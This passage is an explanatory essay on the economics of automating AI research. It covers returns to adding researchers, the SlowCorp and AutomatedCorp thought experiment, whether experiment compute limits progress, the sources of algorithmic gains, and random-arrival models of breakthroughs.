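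AI researchers may coordinate more easily than people do. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a project can use, but not to remove the limit. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. His model makes forecasts of its timing less certain, but it can't be used to make better ones until someone measures how fast the limit rises.

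### The slow corporations thought experiment

Faster researchers avoid part of this problem. If one person thinks 50 times as fast, each step still follows the one before, but the thinking between experiments takes a fiftieth of the time. Greenblatt and Lifland use this distinction between more researchers and faster ones in their 2025 post, which compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

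| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company today | A leading company's staff after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

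AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI researchers for a year, each 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they argue that it should bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why returns should run out at exactly the speed and ability of present-day people.

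Greenblatt and Lifland consider several possible explanations. People may do unusually badly with only a week, because they need time to settle into a task. Adding staff may also help less as a company grows. To allow for this, they give SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff but AutomatedCorp 50 times as many. Each change alters the pace about threefold if λ is about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. They chose these exponents to be cautious and did not estimate them. If the effects multiply, most of their twentyfold speed-up comes from faster and better researchers, and the 50-fold headcount contributes a factor of only about three.

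Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who do research 50 times as slowly as people. If the aliens asked whether becoming as fast as humans would help them, they would be wrong to conclude that the extra speed is useless. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that people should not assume their own position is different unless they have a specific reason to think they are near a limit.

One commenter objected that laboratories have adapted to their present mix of people and machines. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and a normal large training run would not finish in the week it has. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have designed its training runs to finish in a day and automated much more of its routine testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter did not know by how much. On this view, part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from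 the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp would not get a matching advantage.

Another commenter imagined a different SlowCorp, whose staff work only four hours a year while 200,000 chips run continuously for 50 years. The commenter thought this version would probably achieve much more than the original, because ten times as many chips generally cannot finish a training run ten times as fast. The post had told readers to ignore such difficulties, but the commenter found this impossible. Commenters also debated whether a shortage of large experiments would hold AutomatedCorp back, which is a question more about computing power than about people.

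These objections weaken the argument from symmetry, because readers who feel certain that SlowCorp would fail may be reacting to its chips or deadline instead of its shortage of labor. But the objections do not show that AutomatedCorp's speed-up would be small. Greenblatt and Lifland say that experiments varying the amount of labor could reveal more than such comparisons.

### How to measure λ directly

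The most direct test would be to give the same problem to groups of different sizes and compare how far they get in the same time. Trammell suggests doing this with AI agents, by having increasingly large groups try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Programmers already compete to train it to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible.

Suppose 10 agents reduce the training time by 5% in a day, and 100 agents starting from the same program reduce it by 12%. On a logarithmic scale, the larger group has made about 2.5 times as much progress with ten times as many agents. λ would then be about 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 10,000 agents would show whether λ stays constant, as the Jones model assumes, or falls toward zero, as Trammell predicts.

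The test has to be short because a group that gets further also reaches harder problems, and the experimenters could mistake this rising difficulty (β) for a low λ. They would also have to decide how to allocate computing power. If every group has the same number of chips, the test measures the effect of extra labor alone. If each agent brings its own chips, it measures the effect of increasing labor and computing power together.

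Experimenters could separate some of the causes of a low λ. Weaker recruits could not be one of them, since the agents are equally able. Counting how often different agents make the same discovery would measure duplication, and comparing isolated agents with agents that share their results would show how much coordination helps. Trammell also proposes testing how the useful size of a group changes when developers spend more on coordination tools. The results might not apply to people, who think less alike than copies of one model, or to problems whose experiments take weeks.

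METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. That figure measures the return to spending, but it does not show whether ten people working for a day would achieve as much as one person working for ten days.

Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests another way to use the contest. If later improvements work just as well without the earlier ones, different people could have found them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in sequence. An experimenter could test this by adding each later improvement to the original program. According to METR's history of the contest, early records came mainly from changes to the model's overall design. Changes to its attention mechanism and to how it divided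 work among processors followed, and improvements to the optimizer and low-level code became more common later. That order might mean that each kind of improvement depended on the last, or only that competitors tried the most obvious ideas first.

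## Whether computing power limits what extra researchers can do

No theory yet lets AI researchers predict from a large neural network's design how well it will perform, so they have to train models to find out. Typically they train a small model with and without one change to the training process, then repeat the comparison with larger models if the result looks promising. If a laboratory's chips are already busy, newly hired researchers have to wait to test their ideas.

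One researcher in Forethought's interviews said a laboratory could improve many things, including a model's architecture, its training data and the numerical precision of its calculations, but that testing any of these changes would still take computing power. The interviewers also heard about work that needs few chips and depends more on talent. This includes fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a task, and much of the work of writing better prompts and building software around a model.

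### How laboratories divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that paid for final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. They put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It made its own estimate of the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges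 give $400 million to $500 million. These figures are rough, but even if the final runs had cost twice as much, four fifths of the spending would have gone elsewhere.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' models.

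| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai.

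The figures measure spending, not calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably smaller than their share of the spending. The large share still shows that laboratories find experiments worth paying for, but not whether more researchers could have learned as much from fewer experiments.

### How easily researchers can replace computing power

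Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (σ). For AI research, it combines researchers and experiment compute into research effort (S):

S = [w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- L is the number of researchers and K is experiment compute, each measured relative to its present level, so both start at 1.
- w is the weight on researchers, between 0 and 1.
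- σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes L^w × K^(1−w).

Suppose the weights are equal, experiment compute stays fixed, and the laboratory hires ten times as many researchers. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1 and the outer exponent is also −1:

S = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8

If σ is 2, the inner exponent is 0.5 and the outer exponent is 2:

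S = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² = 4.3

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the harmonic average from Benjamin Jones's model, so effort never exceeds 2, however many people the laboratory hires. The table also includes a case where σ is slightly below 1.

| Researchers, with experiment compute fixed | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
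| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 6 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as many | just under 2 | 10 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits how much extra researchers can speed up progress, but the limit varies enormously. For the middle case, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A limit that high would have little effect on a company for a long time. The formula is symmetric, so with equal weights and σ at 0.5, a laboratory that kept its present staff and bought unlimited chips could only double its research effort.

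These figures are for research effort. The pace of progress rises less if the duplication exponent (λ) is below 1.

Researchers can make up for limited computing power mainly by choosing and running experiments better. They can stop a failing run early, or notice before starting a run that it would answer the wrong question. One researcher in the Forethought interviews guessed that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could save a lot of computing power. Another thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could get.

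### What the laboratories' budgets suggest

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories. Its 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

They inferred σ from how the laboratories responded to prices. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 2, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use four times as much computing power per researcher, so the share of its budget spent on computing power will rise. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 41% more, because extra chips are of little use without people to plan the experiments, and that share will fall.

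Whitfill and Wu measured computing power both as the raw amount and as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. They calculated that number by dividing research compute by the compute used to train those models. Each such experiment takes more chips as models grow, so a laboratory can own far more computing power than before and still run no more of them.

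When computing power was measured directly, the estimated σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers could easily replace chips. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the measure was the number of frontier-scale experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

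Both results reflect the rising share of research spending that goes to computing power. Each calculation has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so a laboratory that spends a growing share of its budget on computing is probably using it to replace researchers. But each frontier-scale experiment has become more expensive, because models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. If laboratories spend a growing share on these experiments even as they become more expensive, they probably cannot do without them.

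| Data used | σ with raw computing power | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratories and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the pattern the same in every version, but the last row is less reassuring. Its estimate of σ for raw computing power is 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could be above or below 1. Even if σ is 0.89, effort could still rise up to about 300-fold with equal weights, so the ceiling would hardly matter in practice.

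The frontier-scale estimate has a more serious problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices. They warn that the result "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

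It has probably changed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Other inputs are also uncertain, because the staff counts include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

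Whitfill and Wu leave the matter open. They have better data for the version that uses raw computing power, but if that version were correct, controlling for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. Both later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of automated research but leaves the limits imposed by experiment compute to future work.

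The answer determines whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, continued acceleration requires only that the return to research effort (r) be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on researchers must exceed 1, so a weight of one third would require an r above 3. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. With σ only slightly below 1, though, a long temporary acceleration would still be possible.

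### The objection from history

A low σ for raw computing power is hard to reconcile with the past decade. Suppose a laboratory's experiment compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as fast as the largest training runs have grown, while its staff doubled every year. After ten years it would have 3.4 million times the computing power and about 1,000 times the researchers. If both inputs had started with equal weights and σ were 0.5, doubling its computing power again would raise its research effort by less than 0.02%, while hiring 10% more people would raise it by almost 10%.

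Such a laboratory would put nearly all of its extra money into salaries. Real laboratories have kept buying chips, and salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Better software has made each researcher more productive, so the effective research workforce has grown faster than the headcount, but this productivity gain would have to close a gap of more than a thousandfold.

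People who expect a bottleneck can reply that the relevant input is the number of experiments near the frontier scale. If a laboratory has nine times as much computing power for experiments as its largest model takes to train, it can run nine experiments at full scale or 900 at 1% of that scale. If its computing power for experiments and the amount needed to train its largest model both grow a millionfold, it can still run only nine or 900. The number of researchers has then grown much faster than the number of useful experiments, and the laboratory has had to buy vast numbers of chips just to keep the number of experiments from falling. That spending would be consistent with a low σ.

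The reply also weakens one argument for a software explosion. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, expect experiments to need less computing power as algorithms improve. That is true for a model of fixed ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if a better algorithm makes the largest model and the experiments equally efficient, the number of frontier-scale experiments does not change.

However, the reply assumes that the smallest useful experiment grows in step with the largest model. If researchers became ten times better at predicting the behavior of large models from small ones, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. Similarly, Henry Josephson writes in a guest essay for Epoch AI that a central question in the debate about a software explosion is whether the most important improvements show up in small models.

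### Improvements that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the history of language models. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement from a system to see how much worse it gets. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer, such as the optimizer or the method of tracking word order, with older or simpler versions and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made the model 7.9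 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding generous estimates from other research for untested improvements raised the total to only about 76 times.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave a 352-fold gain from the early Transformer alone.

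Another gain came from a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential rule in 2020, which researchers at DeepMind corrected in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" rule, under which model size and data grow at the same rate. The two rules work about equally well for small models but not for large ones. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

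Together, the innovations counted can explain a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings. The Transformer contributed about 8.5 doublings and the Chinchilla rule about 2, together 88% of the total. The other innovations combined contributed fewer than 1.5.

The experiments used small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and a slight error in the LSTM's trend would change them considerably. A 6.5-fold gain remains unexplained. Gundlach and his co-authors ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks might account for most software progress, and they did not study the reinforcement learning and reasoning methods developed since 2023.

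If the result holds, measured algorithmic progress can rise without new ideas. A laboratory that only trained larger and larger Transformers would appear to improve its algorithms by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Estimates of r that credit all measured progress to research effort could therefore be crediting researchers with gains that came from buying chips for larger training runs.

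The experiments are less clear about whether researchers need large models to discover improvements. An eightfold advantage is easy to notice, so a team with only small models could have seen that the Transformer was better, though not how much better. The scaling rule is a stronger example of limited computing power holding back research, because small experiments contributed to the original mistake. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers would need a large computing budget to find them.

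Cunningham and colleagues accept that past improvements favored large models, but suggest this may be because researchers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale while their computing budgets were growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that made the most of a fixed budget, and they could not have tested methods that needed far more chips than they had. If computing power stopped growing, they might turn to algorithms for small training runs, as some university researchers already do.

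Cunningham and his co-authors use an extreme model to show what would happen if researchers could not change direction. In it, a system's capability is its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. In this model, a million extra researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually produce better algorithms that did not raise capability.

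The historical data cannot be used to separate the two explanations, because the leading laboratories' computing budgets grew throughout the period. The success of university researchers on small budgets is modest evidence that researchers can change direction, but it does not show that progress would be as fast.

### Buying chips and people together

A company with more money can spend some of it on computing power as well as salaries. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on people and two thirds on computing power for experiments, and this is the best split at current prices. It then doubles its budget while prices stay the same.

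| What the extra money buys | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many people and twice as many chips | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Chips only (2.5 times as many) | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| People only (4 times as many) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

If the laboratory doubles both its researchers and its computing power, its research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The elasticity matters mainly when one input grows and the other cannot, so it is more important to predictions about AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips than to predictions about a growing industry. Laboratories are buying chips quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, although that figure also covers serving customers.

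One researcher Forethought interviewed expected a company with many AI workers to assign some of them to profitable tasks and spend the earnings on computing power. Even with that money, chip factories, electricity supplies and regulation can limit the growth of computing power.

If researchers need frontier-scale experiments, the laboratory also has to increase its experiment compute faster than the computing power used to train its largest model. If it doubles both of these along with its staff, it can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. Its research effort then rises by only 20% with σ at 0.5, and barely rises with σ near zero.

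## Models in which breakthroughs arrive at random

The Jones equation treats progress as a steady flow. That suits thousands of small efficiency gains, but a conceptual advance such as the attention mechanism is a single discrete event. Economists often model such events as arriving at random times. In these models, adding researchers shortens the expected wait for a breakthrough but cannot guarantee one by any particular date.

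### A constant chance each year

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event which has not yet happened, such as a breakthrough, happens. In the growth model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, innovations arrive by a Poisson process, meaning that they come independently of one another at an average rate that depends only on current conditions. The economist Samuel Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, points out that models of this type make inventive output proportional to research labor, so doubling the researchers doubles the hazard. Adding the duplication exponent (λ) gives a more general version:

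hazard = a × N^λ

N is the number of researchers, and a is a constant that reflects how hard the breakthrough is to find. If N stays the same, the average wait is 1 divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 2% a year means an average wait of 50 years.

The median wait, by which the breakthrough has an even chance of having happened, is shorter than the mean because a few very long waits pull up the mean. The chance that the breakthrough has not happened after t years is e^(−hazard × t), which falls to one half when t = ln 2 / hazard = 0.693 / 0.02 = 34.7 years. Doubling the workforce once would cut this median to 17.3 years if λ were 1, 24.5 years if λ were 0.5 and 29.1 years if λ were 0.25.

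The difficulty exponent (β) plays no part here, because researchers are waiting for one event that gets neither harder nor easier to reach over time. With a constant hazard, if the average wait is 50 years at the start, it is still 50 years after a field has searched for 30. A constant hazard would be reasonable if researchers tried unrelated approaches and learned nothing from their failures.

### A growing workforce

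If the number of researchers grows at a continuous rate g, the hazard in year t is h × e^(λgt), where h is the hazard at the start. Adding up the hazard from the start to year t gives:

cumulative hazard = h × (e^(λgt) − 1) / (λg)

The median wait ends when this sum reaches ln 2. If M is the median wait at constant headcount, then h is ln 2 / M, and solving for t gives:

median wait = ln(1 + λgM) / (λg)

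For a starting hazard of 2%, M is 34.7 years. If g is 0.2, the workforce grows by about 22% a year, and with λ at 1 the median wait is ln(7.93) / 0.2, or 10.4 years. The table also includes a breakthrough that is three times as hard to find, for which the median wait at constant headcount is 104 years.

| λ | Median wait if M is 34.7 years | Growth of the workforce by then | Median wait if M is 104 years |
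|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 years | 8-fold | 15.4 years |
| 0.5 | 15.0 years | 20-fold | 24.3 years |
| 0.25 | 20.1 years | 56-fold | 36.5 years |

Even when λ is only 0.25, a growing workforce shortens the median wait by more than 14 years, although by the end of that wait the field has 56 times as many people. Growth also makes difficulty matter less. At constant headcount, a breakthrough that is three times as hard takes three times as long, but with λ at 1 and 22% growth, the extra difficulty adds only five years.

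Growth also narrows the range of likely dates. At constant headcount, there is a 10% chance that the breakthrough comes within about 5 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 115. With growth and λ at 1, those times become about 4 and 16 years. The figures with growth assume that the workforce can keep growing at the same rate until the breakthrough arrives.

### Several missing ideas

AI may be missing several ideas rather than one. If each idea makes sense only after researchers have found the one before, the average waits add up, so k ideas take k / hazard years on average. Three ideas, each with a hazard of 2% a year, would take an average of 150 years.

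If researchers can look for all of them at once, the first discovery comes sooner because any of the k ideas will do. Its average wait is 1 / (k × hazard). The next takes 1 / ((k−1) × hazard), and so on until only one is left. The average total is:

(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) / hazard

| Missing ideas | Average wait in sequence | Average wait in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 3 | 150 years | 92 years |
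| 5 | 250 years | 114 years |
| 10 | 500 years | 146 years |

The parallel figures assume that each idea has its own full team. If the field instead divides one workforce among three ideas and reassigns people after each discovery, the time saved depends on λ. With λ at 1, the search still takes 150 years on average. With λ at 0.5, it takes about 114 years, because small teams working on different problems duplicate less work than one big team.

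Early success is much less likely when a breakthrough requires several ideas. An idea with a hazard of 2% a year has an 18% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance that three such ideas all arrive within ten years is 0.6% if separate teams pursue them at the same time, and 0.1% if each idea depends on the one before it.

Researchers also need time to find out whether an idea works. Suppose that each of three sequential ideas takes two years to test before anyone can build on it. The average total is 156 years. With 100 times as many researchers and λ at 1, the search takes 1.5 years and the testing still takes six, so the total falls to 7.5 years, about a twenty-first of the original. If λ is 0.5, the total falls only to 21 years. It cannot fall below six years, however many people the field hires, unless someone finds a faster way to test.

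### Searching for the best idea so far

In a Poisson model, each breakthrough is as easy to find as the last. Kortum explains why later ones might be harder. In his model, researchers draw ideas at random from a pool of possibilities, and an idea is useful only if it beats the best one found so far.

The first idea is always a record. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and the thousandth has a chance of one in a thousand. The expected number of records among I ideas is therefore:

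1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/I ≈ ln I + 0.577

A thousand ideas produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce about 14.4. The larger search takes a thousand times as much work but produces fewer than twice as many records. This holds whether good ideas are common or rare, as long as the draws are independent and no two ideas are equally good.

The number of records a field sets each year therefore depends on that year's research divided by all its earlier research. With a constant staff, a field sets records half as often after 20 years as it did after ten. If its staff grows by 5% a year, it eventually sets records at a constant rate.

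Kortum built the model to explain a puzzle about patents. The number of industrial scientists and engineers in the United States had grown dramatically since the 1950s, but the number of domestic patent applications had shown little trend since the 1920s. Patents granted to residents of France, Germany and Britain showed no trend between 1952 and 1990 either. The model predicts that a growing workforce will produce a constant flow of patents if companies patent only ideas that beat the best existing ones.

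Companies might instead have started patenting a smaller share of their inventions. Kortum had earlier concluded that this must be part of the explanation, but surveys of research managers did not support it, and his model leaves it out. More recently, however, Teresa Fort and her co-authors found no decline after 1977 in the average firm's patents per research dollar.

### Heavy and thin tails

How much better each record is than the last depends on the tail of the distribution, the far end where the rare, excellent ideas are. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, ideas become rarer by a constant factor with each extra unit of quality, while in a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, they do so with each doubling of quality. Economists have found Pareto distributions in city sizes, firm sizes and incomes, where the largest values are many times the typical one.

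The table compares the average quality of the best idea when researchers draw ideas from three distributions. In the Pareto example, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds q is 1/q².

| Distribution of ideas | Best of a thousand | Best of a million | Best of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (any value from 0 to 10 equally likely) | 9.99 | 9.99999 | almost exactly 10 |
| Thin tail (exponential, average 1) | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
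| Heavy tail (Pareto, average 2) | 56 | 1,772 | about 56,000 |

In the bounded case, research soon stops producing better ideas. In the thin-tailed case, a thousand times as much research adds about 7 units to the quality of the best idea, so a workforce that grows exponentially produces only linear improvement. In the heavy-tailed case, the same increase makes the best idea about 32 times as good, and exponentially growing effort sustains exponential progress. Kortum proved that in his model, only a Pareto distribution lets a constant flow of patents produce a constant rate of productivity growth. He published a later version of the work as *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997).

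In the Pareto version, the best technology grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to a power γ (gamma), which measures how heavy the tail is and equals 0.5 in the example above. In the Jones equation, this corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1/γ, so γ equals the return to research effort (r). The model therefore produces steeply diminishing returns without any duplication.

Kortum reports that statistical estimates of γ are generally below 0.1. If γ is 0.1, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by only about 7%. When he used such low values, industrial research explained 10% to 20% of measured productivity growth.

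AI does not fit the model well. Many estimates of r for AI are around 1 or higher, but Kortum requires γ to be below 1, because at 1 the average idea would be infinitely good. The mismatch may arise because discoveries in AI improve the pool from which later ideas come. Kortum left such spillovers out of the 1994 version to keep it simple and suggested adding them later. Alternatively, some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs, which would make the estimates of r too high.

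### Combining existing ideas

New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and 100 allow more than 10^30. In the slides for his paper on the subject, Charles Jones notes that even a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

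In his 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*, Martin Weitzman argued that combining existing ideas would make the supply of potential ideas explode. According to Tom Cunningham's summary in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay on innovation, this means that researchers run short of capacity to test ideas long before they run short of ideas.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones shows that exponential growth is possible without a heavy tail if the number of draws grows combinatorially. Suppose N ingredients can be combined into 2^N recipes, whose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The best recipe then has a quality of about ln(2^N), or 0.69 × N. Doubling the number of ingredients from 100 to 200 raises the quality of the best recipe from about 70 to about 139. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

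Kortum's and Jones's models can both explain steady growth, but they predict different patterns of discovery. In Kortum's model, record-breaking ideas arrive at a constant rate, and each is on average the same percentage better than the last. Cunningham explains that in Jones's model, researchers find more and more good ideas, but each one matters less.

The calculation assumes that researchers can find the best of all possible recipes. But 200 ingredients make about 10^60 recipes, and no workforce could test more than a tiny fraction of them. If each researcher can test only a fixed number per year, the number of draws grows only as fast as the workforce, and the thin tail again limits progress to a linear rate. To find the best recipe, researchers would need theory, intuition or a predictive model to rule out most recipes without testing them. Also, if a constant workforce adds the same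 number of new ingredients every year, quality rises linearly, so its growth rate falls.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, add the assumption that no researcher knows all the ingredients. When the world's stock of knowledge is A, each researcher has access to A^φ of it, with φ (phi) between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and the world knows 100 things, a researcher can use ten of them, or 10%, which allows 1,024 combinations. When the world knows 10,000 things, the researcher can use 100, or only 1%, but these allow more than 10^30 combinations.

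Most of those combinations are worthless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. In the limiting case of the model, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, which cancels out the explosive growth in combinations. The model then gives the same relationship between knowledge and new ideas that Jones proposed in 1995. Ideas can therefore get harder to find even when the number of possible ideas is enormous. Agrawal and his co-authors think AI could help by giving researchers access to more of what is already known and by predicting which combinations are worth trying.

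### Whether one attempt helps the next

Kortum's calculation treats every draw as independent. Cunningham points out that this would make a caveman as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer. In reality, the chance was zero before computers existed and rose as people developed neural networks, faster chips and large collections of text. The chance of a breakthrough can therefore jump when someone finds a missing prerequisite, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

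Cunningham distinguishes three kinds of "landscape", meaning the way that the quality of one possible idea relates to the quality of others:

- In a random landscape, testing one idea reveals nothing about any other. Researchers only need to remember what they have tried, and progress depends on how many tests they can run. Searching for new viruses is an example.
- In a rugged landscape, similar ideas have similar results, but a test reveals little about distant ones. Researchers can improve on what they have by small steps and may get stuck with a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood.
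- In a regular landscape, a hidden structure connects distant ideas. Enough results, properly understood, let researchers predict the quality of ideas that nobody has tested. Protein folding turned out to be like this.

Extra researchers help in a random landscape only by running more tests, so they add little if a laboratory's chips are already busy. In a regular landscape, they can also help by understanding the existing results better. Cunningham thinks that good predictions are valuable even where testing is expensive, as it is for drugs and pretraining runs. He disagrees with the view he attributes to Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis of Google, that AI will be useful only where testing is cheap. In his notes, he lists improving algorithms as an example of a regular landscape, but he does not test this against data.

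*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models researchers who can rank ideas before testing them. The researchers start with the most promising candidate, so the hazard, or the chance that the next test succeeds, falls with each failure. Suppose four candidate drugs have a 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance of working. Testing them in that order and stopping at the first success takes 2.5 tests on average, compared with 3.5 in the reverse order. The chance that at least one drug works is 59% in either order.

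Failures can also raise the hazard. If researchers know that exactly one of 100 equally promising methods works, the first test has a 1% chance of success. After 50 failures, the next test has a 2% chance, and after 99 the remaining method is certain to work. A constant hazard lies between these cases and is a reasonable assumption only when researchers have a very large number of similar ideas to try.

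A laboratory with enough people and equipment could test all four drugs at once. If each test took a month, it would have its answer in one month instead of an average of 2.5, but it would always pay for four tests. If a new method made each test ten times as fast, a laboratory testing one drug at a time would save more than two months, while a laboratory testing all four at once would save less than one. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that research could settle into either slow tests run in parallel or fast tests run in sequence. A larger workforce mainly suits parallel testing. They also warn that better predictions may achieve little unless laboratories also invest in testing capacity.

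### When nobody knows the hazard

A hazard of 2% is easy to calculate with, but nobody knows the real figure for any missing idea in AI. Years of searching without success provide some evidence about it. Suppose that a breakthrough is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 10% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 0.4%. The expected hazard is then 5.2%. If ten years pass without success, the hard case becomes more likely and the expected hazard falls to 3.1%, even though the true hazard has not changed.

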